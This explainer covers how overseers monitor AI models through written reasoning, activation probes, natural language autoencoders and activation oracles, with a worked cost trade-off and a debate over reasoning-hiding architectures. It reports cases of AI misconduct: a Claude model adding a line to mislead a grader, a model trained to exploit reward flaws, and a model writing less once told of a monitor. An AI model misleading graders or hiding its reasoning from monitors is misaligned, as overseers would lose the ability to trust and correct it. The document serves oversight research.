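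This explainer gives an overseer no new information, because it only rephrases text that a monitor could already read. It helps oversight indirectly, by letting developers polish what users see without rewarding the reasoning itself for looking good. According to Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI hid o1-preview's raw chain of thought from users mainly for this reason, and secondarily to stop competitors from training their own models on it. Pachocki adds that the separation is getting harder to maintain, because models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those messages.

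A separate explainer also has nothing to rephrase when the model doesn't write out any reasoning. In *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, researchers trained models to do four tasks silently, including chess puzzles and sorting lists, then asked the models how they had done it. The models struggled to answer. Training models to explain themselves accurately might help, but otherwise the information has to come from the activations.

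### Reading activations with probes

Google already uses probes to detect people asking Gemini for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind them. The probes use activations that Gemini computes anyway, so the only extra work is running the probes. The best ones were about as accurate as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro to judge each request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

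Combining the probe with a language model produced fewer errors than using either alone, though the margins of error were wide. The probe classified cases by itself when its score was very high or very low, and passed the uncertain 8% to the language model.

Kramár and colleagues tested the probes on labeled requests unlike the training examples. Probes trained on short requests often failed on long ones, partly because averaging over a long text diluted a brief harmful passage. Scoring the text by its most suspicious passage helped. Nothing they tried did much to stop attackers who kept adapting their requests until one got through.

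These probes classify what a user wants, which people can label by reading the request. Training a probe to detect a model's intention to sabotage its work would be harder, because researchers have few real examples and can't be sure of the labels.

Good test scores can also mislead. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a detector that scored 0.998, where 1 means ranking every bad case above every good one. The detector could still have been relying on some difference between the two groups other than malicious content. Another detector scored 0.94, but using its warnings to intervene made AI agents less successful.

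### Turning activations into sentences

A probe answers one question chosen in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool that describes an activation without being told what to look for. A natural language autoencoder consists of two copies of the model under study. The first reads one list of activations and writes a description of it. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the original numbers. Training rewards the first copy when the second succeeds:

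share recovered = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations / average squared distance of the originals from their mean)

If the average error is 0.3 and the average distance is 1, the share recovered is 0.7. For the Claude models in the study, the share was between 0.6 and 0.8.

The original model stays frozen, so this method can't lower its accuracy or teach it to hide anything. The method can also reveal what the model leaves out of its written output. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, then added a line to its code stating that it hadn't used one. The model gave no reason in its written output, but the descriptions of its activations referred to a grader and characterized the line as a way to mislead it.

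#### How researchers checked the descriptions

The two copies first learn from ordinary summaries, and a penalty keeps their writing close to that style. But the reward does not require a description to be true or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed other evidence that the descriptions meant something.

One check was to edit a description and see whether the model's behavior changed to match. The description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6, as it began the second line of a couplet, planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed this to "mouse" and rebuilt the activations from both versions. When they added the difference between the two to Claude's own activations, the line ended with the new rhyme about half the time.

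In another check, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether an AI investigator could find a model's hidden motive. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, which led to odd habits such as putting chocolate in recipes. Without access to the training data, the investigator found the motive in only 12% to 15% of attempts when it could read the descriptions, compared with under 3% when it used other tools.

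The descriptions also suggested that Claude thought it was being tested during 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations. When researchers made test prompts more realistic, signs that it thought so became less common or stayed the same.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this does not show what Claude believed. Its activations might only reflect that a prompt looks artificial, and more realistic wording would weaken that signal too. More generally, a sentence can contain enough information to reconstruct an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

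They prefer tests that don't depend on the explanation's own wording. For example, Lindsey and colleagues suggested that Claude works out the capital of the state containing Dallas by first activating a "Texas" feature. When they replaced it with a "California" feature, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The rabbit experiment comes close to this standard, but the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit might only have made that word more likely. In another experiment, changing "reward" to "penalty" made Claude choose odd numbers instead of the even ones it had expected to be rewarded for. This is better evidence because the edit didn't name the new answer.

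#### Where the descriptions fall short

False details are common in the descriptions, which sometimes quote phrases that were never in the text. Training did not make these errors less common. Broad themes are more reliable, as are claims that recur over several tokens.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the false claims by adding a short final stage of training that rewarded accurate ones. They also gave the tool activations from more layers and from earlier in the text. Some of their tests on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, covered information that the model had but couldn't report well. Qwen usually identified a writer's native language or a book's historical period better from descriptions of its own activations than from the original text.

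The tool was less useful for finding the cause of an answer. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 30 questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. If Qwen got the last question wrong, the description was supposed to show whether the mark had caused the error. Performance on this test stopped improving early in training, and the better design didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several activation-reading methods were no better than an ordinary transcript at predicting whether changing a prompt would change the model's behavior.

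Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee more useful descriptions. On math problems that Qwen had to answer immediately, the tool got better at naming a plausible solution method early in training, then got worse, even though reconstruction kept improving. The test also accepted any plausible method, even one the model hadn't used. A description of one activation might reveal an intermediate result without showing what the model did with it.

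Describing activations also takes a lot of compute. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every activation in a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried describing the average of several neighboring activations instead. This helped when the relevant information was present throughout a passage, as when Qwen was making up a result, but it hid information that appeared at only one point.

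Activation oracles are an alternative that takes less compute. They answer questions about a model's activations, such as whether they encode a belief that the model is being tested. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that training one for Qwen3-8B took only 10 hours on a single high-end chip. But the wording of a question can suggest its answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports that oracles give vague answers and made-up details, and that it is hard to tell whether their answers come from the activations or are inferred from the text. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that an oracle can fail to report a concept that is present in the activations, so an overseer shouldn't treat a report of no problems as proof that there are none.

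### Written reasoning only where it matters

Developers could also let a model work silently on most tasks and require written reasoning on the rest. They might require it on tasks that need many steps, tasks where misconduct would be dangerous, or both.

Requiring a model to write out its reasoning has little downside on long problems, because the model needs the text anyway. Reading that text also works best on these tasks, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI developers. Short but dangerous tasks are more difficult, because writing may lower accuracy and the model can act without writing down its intention. Still, the text is often worth having, since OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) concludes that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions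 and outputs.

Google's combination of a probe and a language model suggests a way to choose automatically which tasks need written reasoning. A probe that takes little compute could check everything, and the model would have to redo uncertain cases with written reasoning. That would catch some dangerous tasks that nobody had listed. But the request for written reasoning might reveal to the model that it is being checked, and GPT-6 Astra wrote much less when OpenAI told it about a monitor.

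The list would also need updating for each new model, as models become able to solve more problems silently.

### A worked trade-off

Suppose a company has to decide whether to require written reasoning from a model on two kinds of task, sorting product photos and managing a payment system. The numbers in this example are invented.

In both cases, writing lowers accuracy from 95% to 90%. The model misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks. A monitor catches 50% of the misconduct from actions alone and 90% when it can also read the reasoning, and every catch comes in time to prevent the harm. Requiring written reasoning is then worthwhile if:

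*m* × *c* × *H* > *d* × *E*

Here *m* is the rate of misconduct, *c* is the extra share caught, *H* is the harm from one uncaught case, *d* is the loss of accuracy and *E* is the cost of one wrong answer. The table shows the totals for 10,000 tasks.

| Effect of requiring written reasoning | Sorting photos | Managing payments |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wrong answers | 500 | 500 |
| Cost of each wrong answer | $10 | $100 |
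| **Cost of lost accuracy** | **$5,000** | **$50,000** |
| Extra misconduct caught, on average | 0.4 cases | 0.4 cases |
| Harm from each case | $1,000 | $10 million |
| **Harm prevented** | **$400** | **$4 million** |

For photos, the loss of accuracy determines whether the model should write out its reasoning. Even a monitor that caught all the misconduct would prevent only $500 more harm than watching actions, so writing it out would be worthwhile only if it lowered accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points.

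For payments, the extra share of misconduct caught matters most. Written reasoning is worth its cost if it raises detection by more than half a percentage point. But if the model can misbehave without mentioning it, the text may not raise detection at all, in which case the company would lose $50,000.

The rate of misconduct could change the second result as well. If it were 100 times lower, writing would prevent only $40,000 of harm, less than it costs. Nobody knows this rate for future models, so two people could agree about everything else in the table and still make different choices.

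A probe would change the comparison without affecting accuracy. If it raised detection from 50% to 70%, it would prevent $200 of harm in the photo task, which might cover its running costs. In the payment task, it would prevent $2 million of harm, and adding written reasoning would still be worthwhile because it would prevent another $2 million.

### Should developers protect written reasoning?

Some people would give up capability or efficiency to keep reasoning in text. The Frontier Model Forum's brief recommends preferring architectures that need text for long reasoning until tools for reading activations provide similar insight. It suggests that developers might turn down a small capability gain that made reasoning much harder to read. Winter (2026) takes a firmer position in *Suspicious Minds*, arguing that progress in AI must not weaken people's ability to scrutinize it.

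Reports that Astra uses a looped architecture made this a practical dispute. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, writes that such designs can match ordinary transformers with 50% to 90% less computing power, so developers who avoid them would give up a large saving. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the reports were true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed to an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face. Reading the models' reasoning was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened.

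Many critics were less worried about Astra than about what other companies might do next. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, answered that others might go further, and called for an industry standard. A standard would address a real problem, because a company that keeps its reasoning readable bears an expense that its competitors avoid.

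Others, including Pachocki, expect written reasoning to become less useful whatever the architecture. Pachocki still wants to strengthen it but would combine it with monitors trained to read activations. According to draganover, OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing moving beyond chain-of-thought monitoring.

Methods that read activations are a promising backstop but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere in oversight, according to *Loss of Oversight*, a 2026 UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues. Drawing on interviews with 25 experts, they expect current forms of oversight to erode unless developers intervene. The experts disagreed about whether models that reason in activations will become dominant.

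A third position is to accept some damage to monitorability in return for better-behaved models. Process supervision rewards a model for individual reasoning steps as well as the final answer. It can correct a bad step that happens to lead to a right answer, whereas rewarding only the outcome would reinforce that step. In its brief, the Frontier Model Forum prefers not to train reasoning to look good, but acknowledges that process supervision may turn out to be the right approach even if it makes the reasoning less monitorable.

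The danger is that the model learns to write acceptable steps while doing something else, as happened when Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning for mentioning shortcuts. The risk probably depends on what the reward covers, because penalizing a stated intention creates an incentive to hide it, while marking an algebra step wrong creates little incentive to hide anything. Other methods, such as prover-verifier games and the mutual-information objective from Anwar and colleagues, also train the text, but they reward it for being checkable or informative.

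*Loss of Oversight* recommends keeping the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, so that developers can use them as an independent check. A developer who adopts process supervision could do this by keeping activation readings out of the reward. The developer would then need those readings to check whether the model's written steps were honest, but Bazzani and Mossing found them weak at explaining why a model gave a particular answer.
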